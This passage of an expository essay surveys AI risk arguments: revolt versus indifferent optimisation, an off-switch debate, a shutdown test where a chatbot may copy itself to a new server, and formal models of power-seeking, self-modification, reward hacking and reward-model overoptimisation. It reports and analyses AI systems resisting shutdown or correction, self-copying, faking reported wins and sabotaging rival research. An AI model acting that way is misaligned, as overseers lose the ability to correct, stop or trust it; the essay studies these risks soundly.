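It is also hard to tell how much fiction contributed to these fears. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words for the survey, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people fear now. Researchers could learn more by describing one disaster with several possible causes, such as an AI that resents people and an AI that follows a badly written goal, and asking people which cause they find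 most likely.

### The two fears side by side

| | Revolt | Indifferent pursuit of an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Resentment, revenge or a wish to rule | A better result on the objective |
| What triggers the harm | Mistreatment, or the machine's discovery that it is stronger | People are in the way, or have something the agent can use |
| Does the machine need feelings or a sense of injustice? | Usually, though a bare wish to rule might be enough | No |
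| Would kind treatment prevent it? | Perhaps, if mistreatment is the cause | No, unless the treatment affects the objective |
| What would prevent it? | Fair treatment, or not building machines that can resent people | A better objective, limits on access and resources, and people who can interrupt the work |
| What evidence does it predict? | Harm aimed at particular people, even at a cost to the machine's other goals | Harm to whoever is in the way, which stops when a harmless method works as well |

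Butler's letter fits neither column. In it, people hand over more and more of their lives to machines that don't resent them and don't optimise any single measure. A wish to rule is also hard to classify, since an agent might want power for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Does a wish to dominate have to evolve?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people worry about AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, natural selection gave humans both, but AI systems never had to compete to survive, so they have no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to dominate others. Their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

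*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a similar objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, and says that such predictions "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he adds that people picture intelligence as a wish-granting potion that agents have in different amounts.

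This is a good objection to the revolt story. Translating a letter or playing chess doesn't require a desire for rank. But Pinker also says that goals are separate from intelligence. That is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue for the danger. Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want control. Bostrom can agree that it need not want control for its own sake and still expect it to seek control as an instrumental goal.

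Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this point to LeCun in a public online discussion of the article. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot does better by pressing it, however small the chance of a shutdown. It needs no survival instinct or interest in power to reach that conclusion. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Russell, 2016), he had already complained about people who propose simply switching such machines off, as if the machines would be too stupid to think of that.

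LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without building in safeguards. By this point the argument has shifted from evolution to engineering. LeCun's reply relies on engineers to choose a limited objective and the right safeguards, and Russell's example shows what could happen if they don't. How often they will get it right is an empirical question, which can't be settled by pointing out that machines lack a survival instinct.

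An agent that makes variants of itself and keeps the highest scorers is running a selection process. The paper *The Selfish Machine* presents the optimists' claim that digital systems won't develop selfish drives because they aren't products of natural selection, but that reasoning may not hold for such an agent. As long as people decide which variants to keep, the process resembles dog breeding, and they can breed for obedience. Butler described the machines of 1863 in much the same way. If variants could copy themselves without anyone choosing among them, the ones best at getting copied and avoiding deletion would become more common, whether or not any engineer wanted those traits. People can watch for this condition, which is mostly hypothetical so far.

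### Conflict without resentment

Two sides can also fight over incompatible goals without either hating the other. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in their 2024 law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and a capable AI with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

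Suppose, for illustration, that an AI and people can each attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The AI does better by attacking whether it expects people to hold back (4 rather than 3) or to attack (1 rather than 0). The same reasoning applies to the people, so both sides attack and each gets 1. The AI needs no grievance for this to happen. People have a reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, the AI has a reason to prevent this, and each side can work out the other's reasons.

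Salib and Goldstein propose to change the incentives by giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make enforceable agreements to trade, which might prevent conflict. Suppose trade brings each side a benefit of 3 a year, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year. After two years trade is ahead by 6 to 5, and the gap keeps growing. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection the law gives some animals, would do little to make people safer.

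Trade prevents conflict only while people have something the AI wants. Butler expected his machines to treat people kindly for a similar reason, and he saw that they would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. An AI that can design its successors, make its own chips and run its own power stations would gain much less from trading with people. The proposal therefore seems most promising for AI systems of roughly human ability and least promising after an intelligence explosion.

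Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety. Whether an AI could itself be wronged is a separate question, which depends on whether it has experiences or interests that matter morally. Mistreating a system that can suffer would be wrong even if the system could never hurt anyone. A system without any experiences might strongly resist being switched off because staying on would help it achieve its objective. Whether a system resists or obeys is therefore poor evidence of whether it suffers.

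In *R.U.R.*, Dr Gall tests Radius by pricking his hand and telling him the mill is about to grind him to powder. When Radius's heart flutters and he sweats, Gall decides Radius is hardly a robot any longer. Nobody has such a simple test for a language model, which has no pulse and can write a convincing account of fear because it has learned from people's accounts.

### Models that learn from the stories

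Helena had put Radius in the factory's library so that he could read everything. When Alquist asks at the end why the robots destroyed humanity, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be like human beings must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to "read history". Čapek meant this as a bitter joke about people, but something similar could happen to language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, including plays, films and arguments about dangerous AI.

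A model trained on descriptions of AI systems behaving badly may become more likely to behave that way itself, a possibility researchers call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. If texts in which an AI faces shutdown often continue with the AI resisting, the model learns to predict resistance. Developers later train it to play an AI assistant, and it may apply what it has learned about AI characters to that role. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the problem in a 2025 essay and suggested filtering such texts out of the training data or adding more texts about AI systems that behave well.

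Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

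Because the researchers controlled the training text, the experiment is much better evidence than noticing that a chatbot sometimes sounds like a film villain. But the models were small by current standards, and a tendency that shows up in short tests may not last through a long task in which the agent gets feedback from its surroundings. The experiment also doesn't show that fiction is the main source of bad behaviour in larger models, since a model that had never read a story about AI could still learn to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

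### Four readings of a harmful act

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has told a story about a chatbot facing shutdown and concluded that "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives details that make his conclusion less obvious. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was shutting the chatbot down for that reason. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself onto a new server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has a survival instinct, he described the subgoals that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come up with, which is much closer to instrumental convergence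 than to a survival instinct.

Suppose a chatbot in this position copies itself to the new server. It might be hostile to the company, or it might be pursuing renewable energy without caring what the company wants. It might also have made a mistake with no consistent aim, or be continuing a familiar story about an AI that escapes. A single transcript could fit all four explanations, so researchers have to change the situation and see what the chatbot does.

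To test for hostility, researchers could set up a situation in which the chatbot can take revenge only by giving up some renewable energy. A hostile chatbot would sometimes do this to hurt whoever had mistreated it. It should also do more harm when the staff insult it than when they are polite. An angry message would be weak evidence of hostility, because a model trained on human writing can produce angry text on request.

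If the chatbot is indifferent, whether it does harm should depend on what helps its goal. It has no reason to copy itself if the company plans to replace it with a program that will promote renewable energy equally well. It should also mostly stop resisting if the researchers remove the goal, and how politely people treat it should make little difference. It might be polite to the staff while deceiving them.

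Incoherent error is easier to detect across many runs than in one. An agent with a stable aim may use different methods in different runs, but the results should tend the same way. A confused agent might copy itself in one run, delete its own files in the next, and ignore renewable energy in a third. Its mistakes would hurt its own objective about as often as they hurt the company. Confusion is therefore a less worrying sign of what more capable agents will do, but a confused agent with access to a hospital's records could still do serious damage today.

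If a chatbot resists shutdown because it is imitating stories, its behaviour should depend on the wording. An email that announces a shutdown and mentions a convenient server reads like the opening of a film, and the chatbot might continue the story. Researchers could put the same facts into dull, scattered maintenance records, which would keep the incentive to resist but make the situation less like a story. They could also keep the dramatic email but schedule the shutdown for after the chatbot has finished its work, when it would no longer interfere with the goal. A chatbot that resists only in the dramatic version, even when it has nothing to gain, is probably following a story. Changing the training text, as Tice and colleagues did, tests this more directly but is far more expensive.

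More than one reading can be true of the same chatbot, because imitation explains where a tendency came from and the other readings describe how it works now. A model could pick up a habit of avoiding shutdown from fiction about AI, and later training on long tasks could turn that habit into competent planning. The behaviour would then no longer depend on dramatic wording, so a test based on wording alone would not reveal that it came from fiction. Researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the stories, both before and after the later training.

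## Mathematical models of optimisation and self-modification

Researchers can also study indifference by reasoning about an ideal agent instead of real chatbots. They specify exactly what the agent wants and what it can do, so nobody has to guess at its motives, and readers can check whether a conclusion follows. However, the conclusion applies only where the assumptions hold, and no company has built an ideal agent.

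### When a higher score means a worse result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when it is harmful to optimise a score that covers only part of what a person values. In the model, a list of attributes describes the world, and the person always prefers more of each. A robot's score includes only some of these attributes. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a minimum value. The robot raises its score gradually until it reaches the highest possible value. The main result doesn't depend on a particular kind of AI, because the model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

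The paper's example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. If the system is scored only on revenue and engagement quality, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome for the owner is 5 of each, for a total of 20, while the system scores highest with about 7.1 of each attribute it counts and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

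Suppose a town lets an agent divide 10 million pounds between new roads (a) and repairs to old ones (b), and the agent's score counts only a. The true value to the town is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra million spent on either does less good than the one before, and spending almost nothing on either is disastrous.

| New roads (a), also the agent's score | Repairs (b) | True value |
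|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The town starts in the top row, with too little money for new roads, so the first 3 million that the agent moves help the town as well as the score. After that, every pound it moves does net harm. (The minus signs have no special meaning, since only the differences matter.) A weak agent that can find only 3 million to move looks like a complete success. One that can find 6 million leaves the town no better off than before, and one that can move almost the whole repair budget does by far the most damage and earns the highest score. Its last step, from 9.9 to 9.99 million, raises the score by less than 1 per cent but harms the town more than the first 3 million helped it. A more capable optimiser can therefore produce a worse outcome than a less capable one with the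 same objective, which is the third premise of the argument.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lower bound, because otherwise the robot could give up a little more of it in exchange for something its objective includes. They note that this outcome need not be bad, so they also look for conditions that guarantee a loss. The main condition is, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the town are one way to satisfy it. If the lower bound of an omitted attribute is also low enough, the robot eventually pushes true value below any given level. The town fits the theorem if ln a and ln b are treated as the attributes, since ln b has no lower bound.

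The floors make a large practical difference. If the law requires the town to spend at least 3 million on repairs, the agent has to stop at 7 and 3, where the true value is 3.04. The town ends up better off than it began, even though the score still leaves out repairs. But such a rule helps only if somebody has noticed the omission.

The model also assumes that the robot can always gain by giving up something its score omits, which is sometimes false. Suppose new roads are useless unless lorries can reach them over old ones, so that the robot can spend at most twice as much on new roads as on repairs. Its best choice is then to spend about 6.67 on new roads and 3.33 on repairs, which gives a true value of 3.10. An agent has a reason to look after anything its score depends on. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore first has to find out whether the omitted things compete with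 the score or contribute to it. Experiments on actual AI models can measure how often the true value falls as the score rises.

### Taking what other people are using

The road agent divides a fixed budget, but an agent might also look for a bigger one. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most agents would do so. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proved a version of this claim for a simple world made up of separate regions.

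The agent in their model has a pool of resources and can act in each region, where its actions may use up resources or produce more. Its total utility is the sum of a score for how each region ends up. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. One can then ask whether the agent would leave people in such a region alone.

If the agent can take resources from the region without any lasting loss, at least one of its best plans involves doing something there that produces resources. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere, all of its best plans involve this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the reasoning is simple. Extra resources never reduce an agent's options in the model, so an agent that doesn't care about a region has no reason to leave useful resources in it.

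"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits, and every bit is a 0, a 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside the region where people live. Suppose the people's region has four bits and the agent's has four 0s. If the agent touches only its own region, it has to burn two bits to get the energy to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it ends up with four 1s, and whatever pattern the people's bits had formed is lost.

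A little concern for the people would not prevent this. In another theorem, the agent cares about what happens in the people's region but still takes the resources if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. With a gain of 5, it takes them if the greatest possible loss is 3, but the theorem does not apply if that loss is 8. Stronger concern can also go wrong. An agent in the Bit Universe that also values 1s in the people's region will set as many of their bits to 1 as it can and burn nearly all the rest, even if the people preferred 0s.

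Some writers expect powerful machines to leave the Earth alone because there is far more energy elsewhere in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take both. They argue that it would leave the Earth alone only if stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. This seems right about an agent that nobody can resist. An agent that people could damage or shut down would have to weigh that risk against the gain. Under the same model, it would trade as long as it gained more by trade than by force.

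The agent in this model also finds the best possible plan every time, which in practice would require it to know nearly everything. It is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only awkwardly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits, which matter when applying the theorems to systems that plan badly and run on computers other people own.

### How many objectives favour staying on

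These theorems assume one agent with one objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked how many possible objectives would favour gaining power. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule would yield more reward. Power is roughly the ability to reach valuable states later, whichever states turn out to be valuable.

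In a simple example, an agent can either press a button to shut itself down or enter a hall with three doors. It can go through only one door, and both that choice and shutdown are permanent. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the optimal policy is to stay on and choose a door, even though none of these objectives includes a reward for survival itself.

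The general proof uses a similar symmetry. If an objective makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms gives a second objective that makes that room best. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Their guarantee covers at least half of the variants of any objective. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens this to at least three-quarters in one small environment. It adds that perhaps only one in a million objectives would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

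Developers don't choose objectives at random, so a count of possible objectives is not a forecast. The models that companies train also need not follow optimal policies. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", and a later chapter extends the theory to policies that systems learn. But even a count of everything a system could learn doesn't show what it will learn, since training favours some results over others.

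In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, the philosopher who found only "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence, grants the assumption that an agent's desires are random. He concludes that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and gathering resources. A bias can also be small. If the agent in the hall had to choose between a corridor with 100 doors and one with 101, the corridor with 101 would be better for only 50.2 per cent of objectives.

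Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show not only that agents would seek power, but that many would seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

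He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some extent, but points out that even a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea would count as misaligned. The danger comes from systems that give far too little weight to people losing control, or that value their own goal so much that achievable progress on it outweighs that loss. The second condition is almost the same as the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an agent with a little concern for people. The two sides therefore largely agree about what would make an agent dangerous, but disagree about how likely anyone is to build one.

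As evidence that it is unlikely, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, a possibility Russell raised in a 2019 book. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request. It is weaker evidence about an agent trained for months to raise its score on long tasks, because a model discussing a hypothetical plan isn't rewarded for carrying it out.

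### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

According to Omohundro, an agent that can edit itself will protect its current objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this depends on how the agent evaluates a change, and compares three types of agent, called hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers that it can also type a command that replaces its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, with one that gives every outcome the highest score. Suppose the agent has ten games left. It expects to win six if it keeps its current utility function, but only one if it replaces it, because it would then stop trying.

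| Agent | How it evaluates the command | Value of refusing | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the formula it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present formula, assuming that it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present formula, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. It may then care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect marks, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether it is shut down. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options and could ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes to itself, for instance to run faster.

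An agent therefore won't preserve its objective merely because it is intelligent. It must also foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and judge the result by its current objective. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains systems to collect as much reward as possible, can give an agent the hedonistic incentive instead. Their theorem also covers only the formula that defines the objective. A realistic chess agent would refuse to redefine winning, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

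The realistic agent is the least likely to corrupt its own objective, but it is also the hardest to repair, because it will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly written utility function. The paper acknowledges this as a serious drawback.

### Small mistakes that grow

The proof about realistic agents assumes they never make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption and found that one kind of mistake can grow over time.

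Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discounts future rewards by multiplying their value by a number γ (gamma) for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. The most total discounted reward the agent can expect is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Its planning is imperfect, so the plan it chooses may be worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε (epsilon).

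ε measures the mistake as valued from the first step. The agent discounts a loss at step t by a factor of γ^(t−1), so a self-modification that will cause a large loss much later can look almost harmless at the start. The expected loss at step t can therefore be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, it takes more than 900 steps to reach the maximum. Setting ε to zero recovers the reassuring result of Everitt and colleagues.

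Small errors in the agent's knowledge, by contrast, cause only a limited loss. Suppose the agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 in every situation. With γ at 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs, because it keeps choosing what is best according to a nearly correct utility function and has no reason to make that function worse. Tětek and colleagues get a similar result for slightly wrong beliefs about the world.

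That result probably doesn't help much with the problem of omitted values, because it concerns an agent whose utility function is nearly right in every possible situation. The road agent's score is a tolerable guide when the town splits its budget evenly but a terrible one when repairs get almost nothing, and the agent steers towards the situations where the score is least reliable. A bound on the average error would therefore not protect the town, and a bound on the largest error would be too big to be useful.

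Tětek and colleagues present the growing loss as a worst case. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. The loss also doesn't matter by the agent's own measure, because the agent discounts the future, so it should mainly worry people who care about later years as much as the present. But the result shows that an agent could want to keep its objective, make only small planning mistakes and still change itself into one that works against that objective.

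### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a successor has to judge something more capable than itself. If it could predict every decision the successor would make, it could make those decisions already and would gain little except speed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Someone playing a very strong chess program can't predict its next move but can be almost sure it will win. That prediction relies on knowing that the program is trying to win, whereas the agent can't be sure what a newly built successor is trying to do.

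A cautious agent could require a mathematical proof before changing itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will do better by its present utility function. This approach is limited because a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If the successor will also act on proofs, the agent may insist on proving in advance that those proofs are reliable. It can do this for a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own, but not for one that uses the same system. An agent that always insisted on this would produce a line of successors that could each prove less than the last.

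The agent could test its successor instead, as engineers do, but some doubt would remain. A successor that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent. Even a small risk adds up over many generations. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the objective, the objective has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100.

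*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system as having an inductive bias and an update function. The inductive bias is the preferences by which the system chooses among policies that fit its experience equally well, and the update function revises this bias. The paper defines self-improvement as recursive only when the system also revises the update function. Checks made under the old update function may then no longer apply. For example, if an agent has shown that its method of editing itself preserves its objective and then changes the method, it has to show that the new method does too.

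### Why an agent might decline to improve itself

If successors are so hard to trust, a careful agent might prefer not to build any. The economist Joshua Gans argued this in 2017 using formal economic models. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) notes that these models relied on two debatable assumptions: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could not make such a system share its goals. He tries to reach a similar conclusion without them.

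His example is a paperclip AI that considers building a more capable one. If it tells the new AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart its maker's hardware for the metal. Copying the maker's own goal into the new AI might be no better. Training usually rewards a system for what the system itself does, so the goal may be "the paperclips that I make", in which case the new AI would become a stronger competitor for the same wire.

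The maker could try to avoid this by training both systems on exactly the same objective function, but Salib thinks this would still fail because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with its objective during training rather than the objective itself. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys. When they moved it to an environment with far more keys than it needed, it still collected them all before opening the last chest. The paperclip AI may similarly have learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same function, might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting. That would be an improvement as measured by the objective function, but a disaster for an AI that values bending. The AI could not copy its real goal into its successor either,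 because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that it can read no better than people can.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities. He expects it first to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, then to learn how to build a better AI, and only later to learn how to reliably give one its own goals. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would stop improving themselves until they had acquired the third ability, at least if the choice were theirs. They might also cooperate to sabotage human research that could produce a dangerous rival.

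However, it can be rational for an agent to build a successor that might not keep its goal. Suppose the successor keeps the goal with probability p, and would then achieve k times as much of it as the agent could alone, but would otherwise achieve none of it. An agent that maximises the expected amount should build the successor whenever p × k is more than 1. If the successor would be ten times as effective, the agent should accept any chance above 10 per cent that it keeps the goal. The agent should reject a 5 per cent improvement if that chance is 90 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1, but accept the same improvement at 99.9 per cent. Salib's argument therefore works best for an agent that avoids gambles or has little to gain, and less well for a pure maximiser, the kind of agent people usually worry about.

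If an agent can copy its goal reliably, p is 1, and any improvement with a net benefit is worth making. Salib accepts that such an agent would improve itself as far as it could. He argues that if AIs solved the problem of copying goals early, the world would be safe, because the problem would have to be easy and people would soon solve it too. This doesn't quite follow, because people have to pass on complicated values that they have never fully written down, while an agent may only have to pass on one simple goal. The help-line agent's score is stored outside the model and measures the share of complaints closed, whichever version of the agent closes them. The agent could give its successor the same score by copying a file. That would not guarantee which goal the successor's model learns, but it would avoid the competition between copies, and the agent could check each small edit against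 the score. Salib's argument is therefore least reassuring for an agent with a single measurable objective.

The argument also leaves out the people in charge of laboratories, who already use AI systems to write much of the code for later ones without waiting for the systems to decide that this serves their goals. AI systems could slow progress by refusing only if they had long-term goals of their own and could enforce the refusal. Salib doesn't treat his conclusion as a reason to relax, since people could build a dangerous AI without its help.

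### Limits, updates and uncertainty

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model to examine several fixes. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its score omits. This removes the danger, because any gain in the score is then a real gain, but it can also remove most of the benefit. The road agent could not take money from repairs, so it could do nothing for the town in the table, which has no money left over. If the town instead spent 2 million on new roads and 6 million on repairs, leaving 2 million unspent, the agent could put the rest into new roads and raise the true value from 2.48 to 3.18. The researchers also point out that it would be hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

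Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful about changing the score regularly. At each stage, the score covers the things where a small amount of extra resources would do the most good. While the town spends 2 million on new roads and 8 million on repairs, an extra pound does four times as much good on new roads, so it is reasonable to count only new roads. Once the town spends 5 million on each, the advantage is gone, and the council should stop the agent or give it another score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method yields steady improvement until no such advantage remains, provided the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

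Self-improvement can break the condition about speed. Suppose the council inspects the roads after every round of work, and the agent moves 1 million pounds in the first round, 2 million in the second and 4 million in the third. The true value is 3.04 at the first inspection and 3.22, the highest the town can reach, at the second. By the third it has fallen to 2.20, well below where it started, because the agent became faster while the council inspected no more often.

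Regular updates also require an agent that allows them, and a realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would try to prevent them. One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI's objective to writing a contract, since neither the designer nor the lawyer can write down everything that matters. It lists the *off-switch game*, a model published in 2017, among the attempts to make agents place the same value on being shut down as people place on shutting them down, or at least be indifferent to it.

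Suppose a robot's goal is to do whatever is good for people, and it estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a person who knows which case is true and will switch it off in the bad one, the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the person able to switch it off, even without a separate rule requiring obedience.

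The incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. The robot then does better by ignoring the person. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but an agent that has never considered the possibility that people value road repairs could become very confident and be wrong. Better reasoning about the possibilities it has considered would not correct this.

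Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. An agent that wants new roads today would resist learning to value repairs, because it would then build fewer new roads. An agent that has wanted from the start to give the council whatever it values could treat the same lesson as useful information. It would also have a reason to pass this goal on to its successors, along with its uncertainty about what the council values. But it might still find it easier to persuade the council to want less than to build what the council wanted.

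## Experiments on models pursuing one measure

The theorem on omitted values gives conditions under which optimising a score must eventually do harm, but it does not show how soon this happens with a real AI model. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured how soon it happens with language models, using the kind of score that companies use to train chatbots.

### Pushing a proxy too far

To train a chatbot, a company usually asks people to compare pairs of answers, and then trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. But the reward model is an imperfect proxy for people's judgement, so a chatbot that pursues high ratings hard enough may end up writing answers that people like less. Researchers had often seen this happen, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it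 would have been expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of these judgements to train smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise answers for a proxy's rating and check how the gold model rated the same answers. In this setup, the gold model's rating is the true reward by definition.

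The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation for the proxy. Gao and colleagues measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 when n is 1 and about 6 when n is 1,000. The true reward closely follows the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence.

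In this formula, α is the rate at which optimisation initially improves the answers, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's mistakes offset that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1.

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3.2 | about 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

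True reward peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 it has returned to zero, so the chosen answers are on average no better than the model's first attempt. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They did not test beyond that, so the last two rows are extrapolation, and nobody could generate enough answers to check the bottom one.

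With a worse proxy, the decline comes early enough to observe. Smaller proxies had a larger β. If β were 0.25, true reward would peak at about 150 answers and return to zero by about 24 million. The amount of training data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

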